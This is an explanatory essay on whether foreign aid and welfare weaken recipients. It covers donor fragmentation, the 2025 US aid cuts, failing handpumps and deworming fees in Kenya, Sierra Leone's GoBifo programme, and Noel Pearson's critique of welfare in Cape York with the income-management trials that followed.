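Dutta, Leeson and Williamson propose in *Amplification Effect* that aid strengthens whatever institutions a country already has, making democracies more democratic and dictatorships more dictatorial. If so, an average effect near zero could hide large effects in opposite directions. This resembles the argument that oil harms countries whose institutions are already weak. Both arguments imply that money is most likely to do damage in the countries that most need help, which is a problem for policy.

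### What many small projects do to a ministry

Aid also does harm by taking up officials' time. A health ministry may deal with thirty donors, each with its own projects, accounts and reporting dates. An OECD survey found that donors sent nearly 800 official missions to Vietnam in 2005, more than two a day. Tanzania asked donors to stay away for part of each year so that its officials could prepare the budget.

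Aid projects also need capable local staff, who are easiest to find in the government. Stephen Knack and Aminur Rahman describe a World Bank farming project in Kenya that planned to pay local staff $3,000 to $6,000 a month, when a senior economist in the civil service earned about $250. An economist who takes such a job makes a sensible choice, but her ministry loses someone who could have planned its policy. Knack and Rahman found that the quality of the bureaucracy suffered more where aid came from many competing donors. This finding comes from a comparison between countries, but it is consistent with the salary gap.

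Unreliable payments make planning harder still. Suppose a ministry has a budget of 100, of which donors have promised 40. If a quarter of the donor money fails to arrive, the ministry is short by 10. It can't easily dismiss nurses, so it puts off building a clinic. Jones and Tarp cite research that found that volatile aid shifts spending from investment towards running costs. They also cite a study that links unpredictable aid to corruption.

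A ministry can suffer all of this with honest rulers and attentive citizens. It also has more to do with how donors deliver aid than with how much they give. A donor that paid a predictable sum into the national budget would avoid most of it, though it would give up the control that makes aid different from oil. (How donors design individual projects is a separate problem.)

### How South Korea and Taiwan left aid behind

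South Korea received about $13 billion of American economic and military aid in the three decades after the Second World War, and aid paid for most of its imports in the 1950s. Taiwan received about $100 million a year in economic aid between 1951 and 1965, roughly a third of what it invested. Both then grew rich, and South Korea joined the OECD's committee of donor countries in 2010.

For a while South Korea looked like an example of what Bauer feared. President Syngman Rhee kept an exchange rate that made imports artificially cheap, which increased the country's need for dollars, and his government gave import licences to its friends. After American grants began to shrink and Park Chung-hee seized power in 1961, Park's government took over the banks, lent at low interest to firms that met export targets, and set up a national tax office in 1966. Tax revenue roughly doubled as a share of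 national income in the second half of the 1960s.

The Taiwanese government also kept control of its plans. American officials pressed for economic reforms and got many of them, but Taiwanese economists and engineers ran the planning agencies. Chinese members outnumbered Americans on the joint commission that directed rural aid. Both governments carried out land reform, chose which industries to support and decided which foreign technology to license. They had much less control over their defence, which depended on the United States, and they needed the American market for their exports.

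Paying more tax didn't quickly give people a say over the government. Both countries remained dictatorships until the late 1980s, about twenty years after their governments had learned to set goals and raise money for them.

These two cases show that heavy aid doesn't always create lasting dependence. They don't show that aid caused the success, because both countries had inherited schools and a working bureaucracy from Japanese rule. South Vietnam received even more American help for similar Cold War reasons, but collapsed in 1975 when it lost the war.

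### What stopped in 2025

In January 2025 the Trump administration froze most American foreign aid, and by July it had closed USAID, which ran much of that aid. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that life-saving work could continue under waivers, but few staff were left to handle them and they brought only limited relief, according to the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank. Britain, Germany and Canada also cut aid. Worldwide aid fell by 23% in 2025, the steepest annual fall on record, according to *Global HIV Response Falters as Funding Cuts Raise Fears of Resurgence* (Olugbode, 2026).

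USAID cancelled awards that had supported HIV treatment for an estimated 2.3 million people (Center for Global Development, 2025). American cuts to the World Food Programme in Yemen ended food aid for 2.4 million people. In a mid-2025 survey across 32 countries, 47% of responding clinics and programmes reported disruptions to HIV services, and only 14% of those had fully recovered, according to *Impact of US government funding freezes on the HIV response*.

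Governments moved quickly to protect HIV treatment, but prevention declined sharply. The number of people taking preventive HIV drugs fell by more than half in Cameroon, Nigeria and Zambia, according to Down To Earth's *HIV funding falls by $1.5 billion, putting 2030 AIDS goal at risk* (2026). Olugbode reports that donors had paid for about 80% of prevention in sub-Saharan Africa and that many low-income African countries had relied on donors for more than 90% of their HIV work.

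### Forecast deaths and measured deaths

Estimates of the death toll from aid cuts mostly come from models. The Center for Global Development divides the money cut by the average cost of saving a life, which it puts at $3,457 for health aid. American spending on health aid was $3.1 billion lower in 2025 than in 2024, which implies about 900,000 deaths. Compared with 2023, it was $0.8 billion lower, which implies about 250,000. With humanitarian aid included, the estimate is between 500,000 and 1 million. The method leaves out any money that other governments put in, and the think tank says that without data from the ground such estimates "remain guesswork".

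Longer forecasts vary even more. *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions*, published in *The Lancet* in 2025, projected more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030 from the American cuts. According to Kent (2026), in *One year on from dismantling of USAID*, a second *Lancet* study projected 9.4 million from cuts by all donors if recent trends continued, and 22.6 million if the cuts deepened. The 9.4 million for all donors is lower than the first study's figure for the United States alone, which shows how much the forecasts depend on assumptions about future budgets.

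Global AIDS deaths fell from 600,000 in 2024 to about 570,000 in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *World HIV fight under pressure despite progress*. But UNAIDS, the UN's AIDS agency, warns that its estimates don't yet capture the full effect of the aid cuts. People who miss out on prevention in 2025 may not become seriously ill for years.

Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, calls the first *Lancet* study's model absurd, partly because the model attributes an implausibly large share of the fall in death rates since 2001 to USAID. That objection seems reasonable. The magazine also argues that mortality data from Egypt cast doubt on the forecast, but Egypt is a poor test because it never relied on American money for basic health care as much as many poorer African countries did.

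Individual deaths are easier to establish. Rubio told Congress in May 2025 that no children were dying on his watch. NPR's *Trump's team says 'no children' died from USAID cuts* (2026) names three who did die after American support for their care ended, including Abdullahi Ibrahim, a ten-year-old Nigerian with asthma whose parents couldn't afford drugs that had been free. The cause of a local surge in deaths is harder to isolate. Truthout's *Global Health Workers Describe Impact* links a rise in cholera deaths in the Democratic Republic of Congo, from 409 to 1,888 in a year, to the loss of American water projects in Goma, but rebels also captured the city the month the freeze began.

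The shortage of data is a sign of dependence. Researchers modeling the effects of the aid cuts in Zambia couldn't use the country's electronic health records because the cuts had made them inaccessible, according to *Impacts of US Bilateral Aid Disruptions on HIV Resurgence in Zambia*. Without such records, a government has trouble finding out what it most needs to replace.

### Who replaced the money

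Nigerian lawmakers voted an extra $200 million for health within weeks. American health aid to Nigeria may have fallen by about $500 million, so this covered perhaps 40% of the gap. The Center for Global Development considers that response exceptional for a country at Nigeria's income level. South Africa, which already paid for most of its HIV programme, pledged more. Down To Earth reports that Ethiopia and Uganda maintained or expanded HIV prevention with domestic money and other support. According to SABC News' *Fewer children got US-backed HIV treatment after aid cuts* (2026), Kenya's government trained staff to fill some gaps, but many of the community groups that had helped families stay in treatment had not been replaced.

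Several African leaders treated the cuts as overdue. Uhuru Kenyatta, a former president of Kenya, told a health summit in January 2025 that people had no reason to cry over Donald Trump's decision, since they didn't pay taxes in America. Nigeria's health minister, Mohammed Pate, said that responsibility for Nigerians' health care "ultimately rests on us". That August Ghana's president, John Mahama, hosted a summit in Accra on "health sovereignty", the idea that African countries should set their own health priorities and pay for them. But most African governments have never met their 2001 pledge to spend 15% of their budgets on health.

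In UNAIDS's *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026), the agency's Ugandan head, Winnie Byanyima, welcomes the push for national control but writes that it "cannot mean abandoning international solidarity". She argues that countries with crushing debts can't take over the cost without relief.

The United States now offers aid agreements in which the receiving country also pays. The State Department had signed 32 by July 2026 and says they increase country ownership, meaning that the receiving country sets the aims and runs the work. Under Nigeria's agreement, the United States will pay nearly $2.1 billion and Nigeria about $3 billion over five years. NPR reports that this reduces the American contribution by 22%. Kenya signed a similar deal, but citizens challenged it in a Kenyan court, which in December 2025 suspended the parts that would have shared patients' data with the United States.

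### What a sudden stop can show

The American aid cuts showed that a foreign government could end services without consulting the people who used them. In much of Africa, these services included HIV prevention, community health work and even the systems that counted patients. The people who relied on them had no vote in American elections, and their own governments often couldn't take over the services in time.

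It is harder to tell whether aid caused that weakness. When aid was withdrawn, a country too poor to pay for HIV drugs would have lost services in the same way as one whose government had stopped trying. Nigeria's quick vote is some evidence for the critics, because it suggests that aid had partly replaced money Nigeria could have spent itself. The much poorer countries that relied on donors for nine-tenths of their HIV programmes had far less to draw on.

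The cuts also did not test Moyo's proposal, because she would have given governments five years to prepare and many clinics got a few days. The new agreements come closer to what she wanted. If Kenya and Nigeria are paying for most of their own nurses and drugs when those agreements end, it will be hard to argue that decades of aid had left them unable to do so.

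## Why do donor-designed projects stop working?

Many aid projects stop working after the donor leaves, usually because the donor paid to build something and left its upkeep to people who lacked the money, the spare parts or a strong enough reason to maintain it. Donors have tried to solve this by giving recipients more control. That may help, but there is less evidence for it than its popularity suggests, and in several of the projects that lasted, someone paid for upkeep year after year.

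### Why handpumps stay broken

More than 184 million people in rural sub-Saharan Africa get their water from handpumps, according to allAfrica's *Handpumps Bring Water to Rural African Communities, but Many Are Broken*. *Functionality of handpump water supplies* (Foster, Furey and colleagues, 2020) estimates that about one in four pumps is out of order at any time, or roughly 175,000 pumps in 2015. A 2009 estimate had 36% of pumps out of order, with national rates between 10% and 65%, according to RWSN's *The presence of a handpump* (2024).

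These surveys usually count a pump as working if it produces water, even if it was broken for two months last year. Lane, Diarra and Cronk used data on 1,682 handpumps in ten African countries to explore better measures, such as how long the last breakdown lasted and how many strokes it takes to get water. Some equipment fails within a year. Murray, in *Rural Water Point Functionality*, studied handpumps, taps and other water points that charities had installed in nine countries, and found that 8% of those less than a year old didn't work.

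Suppose a pump serves 50 households and a repair costs $200, or $4 each. If 20 households refuse to pay because they can probably still use the pump once it's fixed, the other 30 owe $6.67 each, and some of them may drop out too. The volunteer committee that collects the money can't force anyone to pay. Even if it raises enough, the nearest shop with the right parts may be a day's journey away, and the parts may be defective. Ask for Water's *Stop the Rot III* (2022) reports that audits and studies in four African countries found faults in between 32% and 90% of the pump components they sampled, though the samples are too limited to show how common the problem is. By this time the donor has closed its project, and the district water office, which never ordered the pump, may have no budget to repair it.

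Donors anticipated some of these problems. In the 1980s engineers designed the Afridev pump so that villagers could repair it with simple tools, and many donors trained village committees to do the maintenance. But Kremer and Miguel report in *The Illusion of Sustainability* that in one large water project in western Kenya, 43% of the wells were useless ten years after the donor stopped maintaining them and trained committees to do it instead.

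### What a small fee did in Kenya

Kremer and Miguel studied a similar problem in the same part of Kenya, where more than 90% of schoolchildren had intestinal worms. Cheap drugs kill the worms, but children soon catch them again, so they need treatment twice a year indefinitely. A Dutch charity, ICS Africa, brought free drugs and health lessons to 75 primary schools in stages, and researchers compared schools that started at different times.

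In 2001 the charity began charging at 25 randomly chosen schools, while 25 similar ones kept free treatment. The fee averaged slightly more than 30 cents per child, about a fifth of the cost. The drugs reached 75% of households at the free schools but only 19% at the schools that charged. The exact price made little difference, so having to pay at all seems to have put families off. Sicker children were no more likely to get the drugs, so the fee didn't steer treatment to those who needed it most.

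The fee also saved the charity very little. With $1,000 of its own money, the charity could treat about 677 children for free, or 728 if it charged the fee and visited more schools to make up for the lower take-up. Families would pay about $218 in fees, or $4.26 for each of the 51 extra treatments, when treating a child for free cost only $1.48.

The health lessons cost at least 44 cents per pupil each year. Teachers and visiting health workers told children to wash their hands, wear shoes and stay out of infected water. A year later, 24% of pupils at these schools wore shoes, compared with 26% at schools that had not yet had the lessons, and the two groups didn't differ significantly in cleanliness or contact with fresh water. Older girls, who didn't get the drugs because of worries about pregnancy, hadn't changed their habits either, which suggests the lessons didn't fail because the drugs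 made pupils careless. The researchers also asked some pupils beforehand whether they would take the drugs. Nearly all said yes, but being asked had no effect on how many took them.

Kremer and Miguel think people put little value on deworming because most of the benefit goes to others. They estimate that three-quarters of the total benefit comes from treated children spreading fewer worms. A child's own family pays for the shoes or drugs but gets only the remaining quarter. Parents who knew more families from the schools treated first were less likely to have their own children treated, and more likely to call the drugs ineffective.

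Perhaps two or three years of free drugs had made families feel entitled to them. Schools with three free years reacted to the fee much as schools with two did, but this is a weak test because both groups had plenty of time to get used to free treatment. The larger dispute is about the drugs' benefits, because in 2015 other researchers found errors in the original estimate of how far those benefits spread to neighbouring schools. The case for subsidising the drugs indefinitely rests partly on that estimate, though the evidence that take-up fell does not.

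Kremer and Miguel advise donors to choose a few projects that do a lot of good and keep paying for them, or to set aside a fund for maintenance. They suspect that donors prefer "sustainable" projects because a single gift that is supposed to work forever is easier to justify to taxpayers, who can't easily check whether it keeps working.

### New buildings in Sierra Leone, but the same meetings

GoBifo ("move forward" in Krio), a World Bank-funded programme in Sierra Leone, tried to make villages better at acting together, so that the benefits would outlast the money. Casey, Glennerster and Miguel (2011), in *Reshaping Institutions*, followed 236 villages, half of them assigned to the programme by computer lottery. Each GoBifo village received $4,667, about $100 per household, for projects it chose itself. Facilitators also spent a total of about six months with each village, helping it set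 up a development committee and encouraging women and younger adults to take part in decisions.

By 2009 the GoBifo villages were 24 percentage points more likely than the other villages to have a community centre and 21 points more likely to have a working latrine. They averaged about three petty traders each, compared with 2.4 in the others.

Casey and colleagues then set every village three tasks to see whether people had become better at making decisions together. First, they offered each village vouchers worth up to $100 for building materials if it added $200 of its own. There were 118 villages in each group, and 62 GoBifo villages and 64 others used the vouchers. Next, they let each village choose between a gift of salt and one of batteries, and watched the meeting. On average, about 25 women came and two spoke, and GoBifo made no difference to either number. Finally, they gave each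 village a tarpaulin, came back five months later to see who was using it, and again found no difference. GoBifo villages were 23 percentage points more likely to have a communal farm, but their people were no more likely to have worked on one.

Casey, Glennerster and colleagues returned to Sierra Leone in 2016, eleven years after the programme began (*Long Run Effects of Aid*, 2021). About two-thirds of the overall material gain remained, and the advantage in public facilities had not measurably declined. The effect on local institutions was positive but tiny, at 0.06 standard deviations, whereas policymakers in the country had predicted about 0.25.

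The GoBifo facilities seem to have lasted better than the Kenyan wells, but some of them, such as cement floors for drying crops, have no moving parts to break. About half of the GoBifo villages also received smaller grants after 2010, and programme staff stayed on the government payroll, so the results don't show the effect of one-off help alone.

Villages may not have needed lessons in organising themselves. In 2016 the district councils offered $2,500 grants to villages that submitted a three-page technical proposal. Experts expected 42% to enter, but 98% did, whether or not they had taken part in GoBifo. Writing a proposal took less money than the vouchers, for which villages had to raise $200 and only about half did. Lack of cash may have held villages back more than poor organisation.

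### Committees, commissions and other imitations

GoBifo left behind committees, plans and bank accounts, but few signs that villages governed themselves differently. Governments often do something similar on a larger scale, copying the form of a working institution without its function. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock (2012) call this isomorphic mimicry in *Escaping Capability Traps through Problem-Driven Iterative Adaptation (PDIA)*. A government can copy a whole legal code this way, or set up an anti-corruption commission with a well-drafted law and a smart office, yet never let it prosecute a minister.

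Donors encourage mimicry when they reward what is easy to check. A finance ministry can quickly prove that parliament has passed a procurement law, but it may take years to find out whether contracts go to better firms. If passing the law is enough to secure money and approval, officials have little reason to do the harder work of improving how contracts are awarded. The state then gets no better at its job, or even gets worse, which Andrews and colleagues call a capability trap.

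Andrews and colleagues propose starting from a problem that local people have named. Suppose villagers and officials in one district agree that water pumps stay broken for 90 days. The officials get permission to try several fixes, such as storing parts at the district office or paying mechanics for each repair, instead of copying another country's water regulator. Every few weeks, they check which fixes shorten the wait and drop the rest. Mechanics, shopkeepers and village leaders take part too, because Andrews and colleagues think reforms need broad support to survive.

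This method seems sensible, but most of the evidence for it comes from case studies, many of them by people who promote it. It also suits donors badly, because an agency that has to tell its parliament what it will buy over the next three years can't easily fund a plan that may change next month.

### What donors promised in Paris

In March 2005 donors and recipient governments made country ownership the first principle of the Paris Declaration. The declaration defines ownership as recipient countries exercising "effective leadership over their development policies, and strategies" and coordinating the work (OECD, 2005). Recipient governments promised to consult widely on those strategies and turn them into budgets, while donors promised to respect and help strengthen this leadership. Under a separate principle, alignment, donors agreed to use recipients' own accounting and procurement systems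 as far as possible. According to Agora, a website about parliaments, a 2008 follow-up agreement in Accra made wider public participation and more use of these systems part of ownership.

The signatories chose 12 indicators to measure progress. The indicator for ownership was whether a country had a sound national strategy, as graded by World Bank staff. A government could therefore score well by writing a good document, which made mimicry easy.

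Halfway to the Paris Declaration's 2010 deadline, the OECD reported good progress in some respects but warned that habits would change only if incentives did. The signatories met just one of 13 targets. Only 37% of countries had a sound enough development strategy, against a target of 75%. An independent evaluation in 2011, with studies in 22 recipient countries, found that ownership had advanced further than the other principles and that recipient governments had changed more than most donors. Killen (2011) was more positive, arguing in *The Paris Declaration* that the agreement had significantly changed relations between donors and recipients. By the 2018 monitoring round, nearly two-thirds of recipient countries had a high-quality strategy, but donors were following governments' priorities less closely than in 2016.

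### Does ownership improve results?

South Korea and Taiwan kept control of their plans and used aid well, but they also had capable officials, so it is hard to tell how much control helped. Most comparisons between countries have the same problem. The Paris Declaration commits donors to rely on a country's systems where these "provide assurance that aid will be used for agreed purposes". Countries with honest, competent ministries therefore tend to get more control, and their projects would probably do better anyway. Stephen Knack found in 2013 that donors used national systems more in less corrupt countries.

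GoBifo can't settle the question either, because its comparison villages got no money. A fair test would need comparison villages where outsiders chose and built the same things. Other studies suggest that the effect of involving villagers depends on which decisions they make. In northern Pakistan, Asim Khwaja found that involving villagers improved projects when they decided matters such as use and management, but harmed projects when they made engineering decisions. Casey and colleagues also cite a study of road building in Indonesia, where guaranteed government audits reduced corruption more than getting villagers to attend accountability meetings did.

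In *Navigation by Judgment* (2018), Dan Honig used ratings of more than 14,000 projects by nine aid agencies to study how much freedom donors give their own field staff. Agencies that let field staff make more decisions tended to do better in unpredictable countries, particularly on work such as legal reform, where results are hard for a head office to measure. Tighter control worked well enough for projects such as roads. The Paris Declaration had listed too little authority for field staff as a problem, but none of its 12 indicators measured it. However, field staff who make their own decisions still work for the donor, so Honig's evidence supports local knowledge and flexibility more than it supports control by recipients.

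Critics also object that "ownership" can mean agreeing with the donor. In 2007 the economist Willem Buiter called the term misleading, because outsiders used it for programmes they had largely designed. From 1999, poor countries seeking debt relief had to write their own poverty strategies. The boards of the World Bank and IMF then reviewed these strategies, so governments that needed the relief had good reason to write what they thought the reviewers wanted.

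A government's ownership of a policy is easier to recognise when donors disagree with it. In 2005 Malawi's government decided to subsidise fertiliser for small farmers. Several major donors opposed the idea and the government paid for it from its own budget, so the policy was clearly Malawi's choice. Harvests rose sharply, helped by good rain, and some donors later contributed. The subsidy was expensive, and economists still argue about its value.

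### Projects that lasted

One of the most successful aid programmes depended on outside support, so it was hardly "sustainable" in the donors' sense. Starting in 1974, international agencies sprayed West African rivers for almost three decades to kill the flies that spread river blindness. In 1987 the drug company Merck promised to donate a treatment for as long as people needed it, and villages later took over much of the distribution. The disease largely stopped being a public health problem in the area the programme covered. Kenya later dewormed millions of schoolchildren a year for free, also with continuing donor support.

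Handpumps can also last if somebody has the job of fixing them. In a trial in rural Kenya, Oxford University researchers put transmitters in pump handles and paid a local team to respond to breakdowns. The average repair time fell from about four weeks to less than three days. A Kenyan company that grew out of the trial charges villages for maintenance, but their payments cover only part of its costs.

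Long-term subsidies leave people exposed if the donor stops paying, as the 2025 cuts showed. A maintenance fund held in the country would reduce that risk, and so would a local government with enough tax revenue to pay the mechanics. Kremer and Miguel thought local governments might be best placed to pay for such services, but when they wrote, Kenya had no locally elected bodies with the power to tax.

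## Does welfare income weaken agency in remote Indigenous communities?

Welfare is better than foreign aid for studying the effects of living on unearned income, because a rich country can pay welfare for generations, while donors can stop paying at any time. Welfare supports a large share of people in many remote Aboriginal communities in Australia. Noel Pearson, an Aboriginal lawyer from Cape York in far north Queensland, argues that it has badly damaged his people. The damage he describes is real, but the evidence suggests that outside control and a shortage of jobs caused more of it than the money itself did.

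### Pearson's argument

Pearson circulated his paper *Our Right to Take Responsibility* in 1999 and published it the next year. In his view, Aboriginal people had always lived in a "real economy", first as hunters and later on Christian missions, because they had to work to survive. According to Neale's *A stake in the game*, Pearson thought equal rights and social security had replaced this with a "gammon", or fake, economy in the late 1960s.

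Pearson argued that the trouble began with equal wages. Once cattle stations had to pay Aboriginal stockmen as much as white ones, they employed far fewer of them. The families who lost their work then received government money without having to do anything in return, which Pearson calls passive welfare. In his account, living on income that carried no obligations also weakened people's obligations to each other. For example, relatives once shared meat by custom, but drinkers now use that custom to demand money from relatives who would rather buy food. Allum, in *Welfare only for the rich?*, quotes him as calling welfare a resource "laced with poison".

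Pearson (2000) did not oppose welfare in general. In *The Light on the Hill*, he praised the Australian welfare state as something workers had fought and paid for, and that gave them schools, health care and security in return. Most Australians used unemployment benefits between jobs, but in Cape York whole communities lived on them. He thought any group in that position would have the same problems within thirty years, so he did not blame Aboriginal culture.

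Pearson's *Address to The Treasury on the Cape York Peninsula Reform Agenda* also described a poverty trap. Suppose an unemployed man gets $300 a week, and the government takes back 60 cents for every dollar he earns. A 20-hour job at $20 an hour pays him $400, but his benefit falls by $240, so he is only $160 better off. If his rent then goes up by a quarter of that gain, he is left with $120, or $6 for each hour he works. He may sensibly decide to stay at home, and then he never learns the skills that would get him a better job.

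In the same speech, Pearson complained that people had taken his phrase to mean only income support. He thought some services did as much harm. If officials or charities take over something a family would normally do, such as getting the children to school, the family stops doing it, and the people who took over come to depend on the work for their jobs. He concluded that governments would have to give up power as well as change the payments.

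### What equal pay changed

In *Where were the Aborigines?*, Wootten (2016) recalls working on the equal pay case as a junior barrister for the station owners. In March 1966 the national arbitration commission ruled that Aboriginal station workers in the Northern Territory must get the same wages and conditions as white workers from December 1968. The owners had warned that they would employ fewer people and that the Aboriginal camps on their land might close. Over the next decade, Aboriginal employment on the stations fell sharply and the camps disappeared. Owners had previously given some support to a whole group in return for the labour of a few, but under the new arrangement they owed wages to the people they employed and had no obligation to support their relatives.

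The first step in Pearson's account is broadly right, although equal pay wasn't the only cause. Helicopters, motorcycles, better fences and road trains were already reducing the need for stockmen. A paper on the National Museum of Australia website disputes that equal wages were bad for Aboriginal workers, noting that men on stations in the Kimberley, in Western Australia, earned between $6 and $20 a week before the change.

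The station economy had also given Aboriginal people very little agency. They worked on land taken from them, often for rations. Two anthropologists who studied Vestey company stations in the 1940s found that people did not want children because they expected Europeans to use the children as they had used the parents. In the equal pay case, the commission heard evidence from about 36 stations but called no Aboriginal witnesses. Many workers wanted land more than wages. In August 1966, about 80 people, mainly Gurindji, walked off Wave Hill station and set up a camp on their own country. The government handed some of that land back in 1975.

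According to Wootten, Pearson himself blamed the decline on equal pay, social security and the right to drink in pubs. All three arrived within a few years of each other, so we can't work out how much harm the payments did by comparing Aboriginal communities before and after the late 1960s. Alcohol could explain much of the violence even if people's sense of obligation hadn't changed.

### Other explanations

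Many Cape York communities began as missions, so the collapse of station work is only part of their history. Kidd's *State Controls of Aboriginal Families and Finances* describes how, for most of the twentieth century, Queensland officials decided whom Aboriginal people could marry, where they lived and what work they did. The state also held many workers' wages in accounts they could not freely use, and in 2019 it agreed to pay A$190 million to settle a claim over the missing money. If people in these communities had little practice running their own affairs by 1970, state control had caused this before welfare arrived.

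The anthropologist Jon Altman disagrees with Pearson about what counts as a real economy. He describes a "hybrid economy" in which people in remote areas combine market income and state support with customary work such as hunting, fishing and gathering. A woman might live partly on benefits, feed her family with fish, and sell paintings of the country where she catches them. Official statistics would probably record her as unemployed. In his view, welfare can pay for an independent way of life instead of replacing it.

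That seems a good description of some places. Curchin points out in *Interrogating the hybrid economy approach to Indigenous development* that Altman based his model on outstations in Arnhem Land, tiny settlements on people's ancestral land. The model is harder to apply to a township where few people still hunt regularly and alcohol is a serious problem. In *The Cape York Agenda*, Pearson doubts that people in such places have freely chosen to stay, arguing that without a decent education they had no other real option.

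Another anthropologist, David Martin, in *Is welfare dependency 'welfare poison'?*, welcomed Pearson's proposals but questioned whether families and communities could enforce obligations again, as Pearson wanted. Evidence from Cape York suggested to Martin that these groups lacked the necessary authority over individuals, and that some of the values that stood in the way were older than both welfare and colonial rule. New Aboriginal institutions might need government help to acquire this authority, but that help could easily turn into control.

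Cape York's communities also differed a great deal under the same welfare rules. *Cape crusader* (Rothwell, 1999) describes Seisia, a Torres Strait Islander community near the tip of the peninsula, which had tourists, an energetic leader and so much business that it was about to leave the government's work scheme. New Mapoon, a few kilometres away and off the main tourist road, had almost nothing going on. Both places received welfare payments, so the payments can't explain why Seisia did so much better.

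### The Cape York trial

Pearson got the chance to try his ideas in July 2008, when the Queensland and federal governments began a welfare reform trial in Aurukun, Coen, Hope Vale and Mossman Gorge. The trial's main institution, the Family Responsibilities Commission, received a notice if a person on welfare neglected a child, broke a tenancy agreement or was convicted in court, or if their child missed too much school. Local commissioners, who were elders and other respected people from the same community, could then call the person to a meeting. They usually tried to agree on a plan or referred the person to a service. They could also place 60%, 75% or 90% of the person's welfare income on a card that could not be used to buy alcohol.

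They used this power sparingly. The official *Strategic review of Cape York Income Management* (Scott, Higginson and colleagues, 2018) reports that the share of the commission's clients under such an order peaked at 20.7% in 2008–09 and fell to 7.7% by 2017–18.

When the government released its evaluation, Jenny Macklin, the federal minister, announced that school attendance in Aurukun had risen from 46.1% in the first term of 2008 to 70.9% in the first term of 2012. Serious assaults had also fallen sharply, but she attributed that to the closure of the town's tavern. The rise in attendance is harder to attribute to one cause, because FaHCSIA's *Cape York Welfare Reform Evaluation* (2012) covers a package of more than 15 projects, including changes to schooling and housing. Neale notes that the evaluation had no externally valid measures of the outcomes the trial was meant to produce, and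 that nobody had completed the cost-benefit analysis in the original plan. The gains in Aurukun were also fragile. In May 2016 the Queensland government twice evacuated the school's teachers because of violence in the town.

Scott and colleagues looked at ten years of data and found mixed results. In interviews, many residents and commission staff said that drinking and violence had declined and that children were doing better. Some may have been repeating the official line, which the review calls "mantra speak". The crime and attendance figures did not always match these accounts. Income management lengthened the time between a person's breaches but did not stop them.

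The community-wide figures are a poor test, though. About 60% of residents were on welfare, and only about a tenth of the commission's clients were under an order at any one time. In a community of 1,000, that is at most about 60 people, so even a big improvement among them might hardly change those figures.

The review gives the local commissioners much of the credit for whatever worked, because they knew the families and people felt heard. An article on the website of NACCHO (2013), the national body for Aboriginal-run health services, also claims that local leaders took ownership of the trial from the start and that it restored Indigenous authority. But Scott and colleagues found that some people in the four communities still felt, despite long consultations, that outsiders had imposed the scheme, though this feeling faded with time.

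### Income management without the elders

The federal government had already tried a much less selective form of compulsory income management. In June 2007, after a report on child sexual abuse in Aboriginal communities, it announced an "intervention" in the Northern Territory and suspended the Racial Discrimination Act to carry it out. As part of this, everyone on welfare in 73 communities had to set aside half of their payments for essentials such as food and rent, whether or not they drank or neglected their children.

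Income management reached communities at different times, so researchers could compare babies whose mothers were under it during pregnancy with babies in places it had not yet reached. In *Unintended Consequences of Welfare Reform*, Doyle, Schurer and Silburn (2020) estimate that the policy lowered average birthweight by 95 grams and raised the share of babies with low birthweight by 3 percentage points. They had expected the children to benefit. The staggered dates help separate the policy's effect from those of the intervention's other measures, such as extra police and alcohol bans, as long as these didn't reach each community at the same time as income management.

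It is not clear how the policy did this. Sven Silburn, quoted by the University of Sydney (2017), says that smoking and drinking during pregnancy did not change, and that the cause could be the policy itself, the chaotic way officials introduced it, or people's anger at the compulsion. Stefanie Schurer told SBS that the new rules changed who controlled money in a household, and that mothers then faced more demands for cash from relatives and more arguments at home. In a related study of school attendance, Cobb-Clark, Kettlewell and colleagues suggest that insecurity about income and a loss of empowerment put families under stress. These explanations are plausible, but neither study measured empowerment directly.

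In 2014, Bray, Gray, Hand and Katz completed a large official evaluation of a later version of the Territory scheme. They found no substantial evidence that it had changed what people bought or how they behaved, and suggested that income management might be making some people more dependent on welfare.

The cashless debit card, which the government introduced in 2016, went further in one respect, because people could not withdraw 80% of their payments as cash or spend that money on alcohol or gambling. The first trials were in Ceduna in South Australia and the East Kimberley. Aboriginal leaders disagreed about the card. In the East Kimberley, Ian Trust supported it, while Lawford Benning backed it at first and then changed his mind. In 2018 the national audit office found the government's monitoring so poor that it was difficult to say whether the card had reduced social harm. Parliament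 voted in 2022 to abolish the card, but the government kept compulsory income management in the Northern Territory.

### Making people work for their benefits

If unearned income is the problem, one remedy is to require work in return. Australia began doing this in 1977 through Community Development Employment Projects (CDEP), under which a community pooled its members' unemployment benefits and paid them as wages for part-time local work. Altman valued the scheme because people could combine it with hunting and art. Pearson wanted more genuine work, and the town clerk of Aurukun told Rothwell that people there saw it as welfare. Governments closed the scheme in stages after 2007.

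From 2015 its main successor, the Community Development Programme, made many unemployed people in remote areas do up to 25 hours of activities a week. Outside companies and charities ran much of it, and the activities were often pointless. In 2015–16 the programme's roughly 35,000 participants received more financial penalties than the several hundred thousand people in the main national scheme. Many remote participants dropped out and lived on their relatives' payments. The government made the activities voluntary in 2021.

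Pearson had warned about something like this in his Treasury speech, where he worried that governments would hire private contractors to manage dysfunction forever. The programme required something in return for welfare, as he wanted, but participants had no say in what the work was or whether it was useful.

The present policy is closer to ordinary employment. The Remote Jobs and Economic Development program, which began in late 2024, was meant to fund 3,000 jobs over three years, with normal wages and conditions, in work that communities want done. In November 2025 the Remote Australia Employment Service replaced the old programme, which had about 40,000 people in it. The first 3,000 jobs would employ about one in thirteen of them, and most of the rest will still be unemployed however willing they are to work.

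### Money without supervision

Payments outside Australia give a better idea of what unearned income does when nobody supervises how it is spent. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians opened a casino in North Carolina in 1997 and shares about half of the profits equally among its members. In the early years each adult received around $4,000 a year. By chance, researchers had been following about 1,400 local children, some of them Cherokee, since 1993.

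In *Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes* (2010), the Native Hawaiian economist Randall Akee and his colleagues compared Cherokee children with their non-Native neighbours, and children who were young when the money started with those who had nearly grown up. In the poorest households, an extra $4,000 a year led to about one more year of schooling by the age of 21, and cut the chance of having committed a minor crime at 16 or 17 by 22%. Parents did not work less, and their relationships with their children seemed to improve.

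The payments also had some bad effects. Another study found more accidental deaths among the Cherokee in the months when the tribe made its large payments, which suggests that some people spent the money on drinking or driving. The tribe keeps children's shares in trust and pays them out at 18 to those who have finished high school and at 21 to the others. This rule looks like something Pearson would have designed, and it may explain some of the extra schooling.

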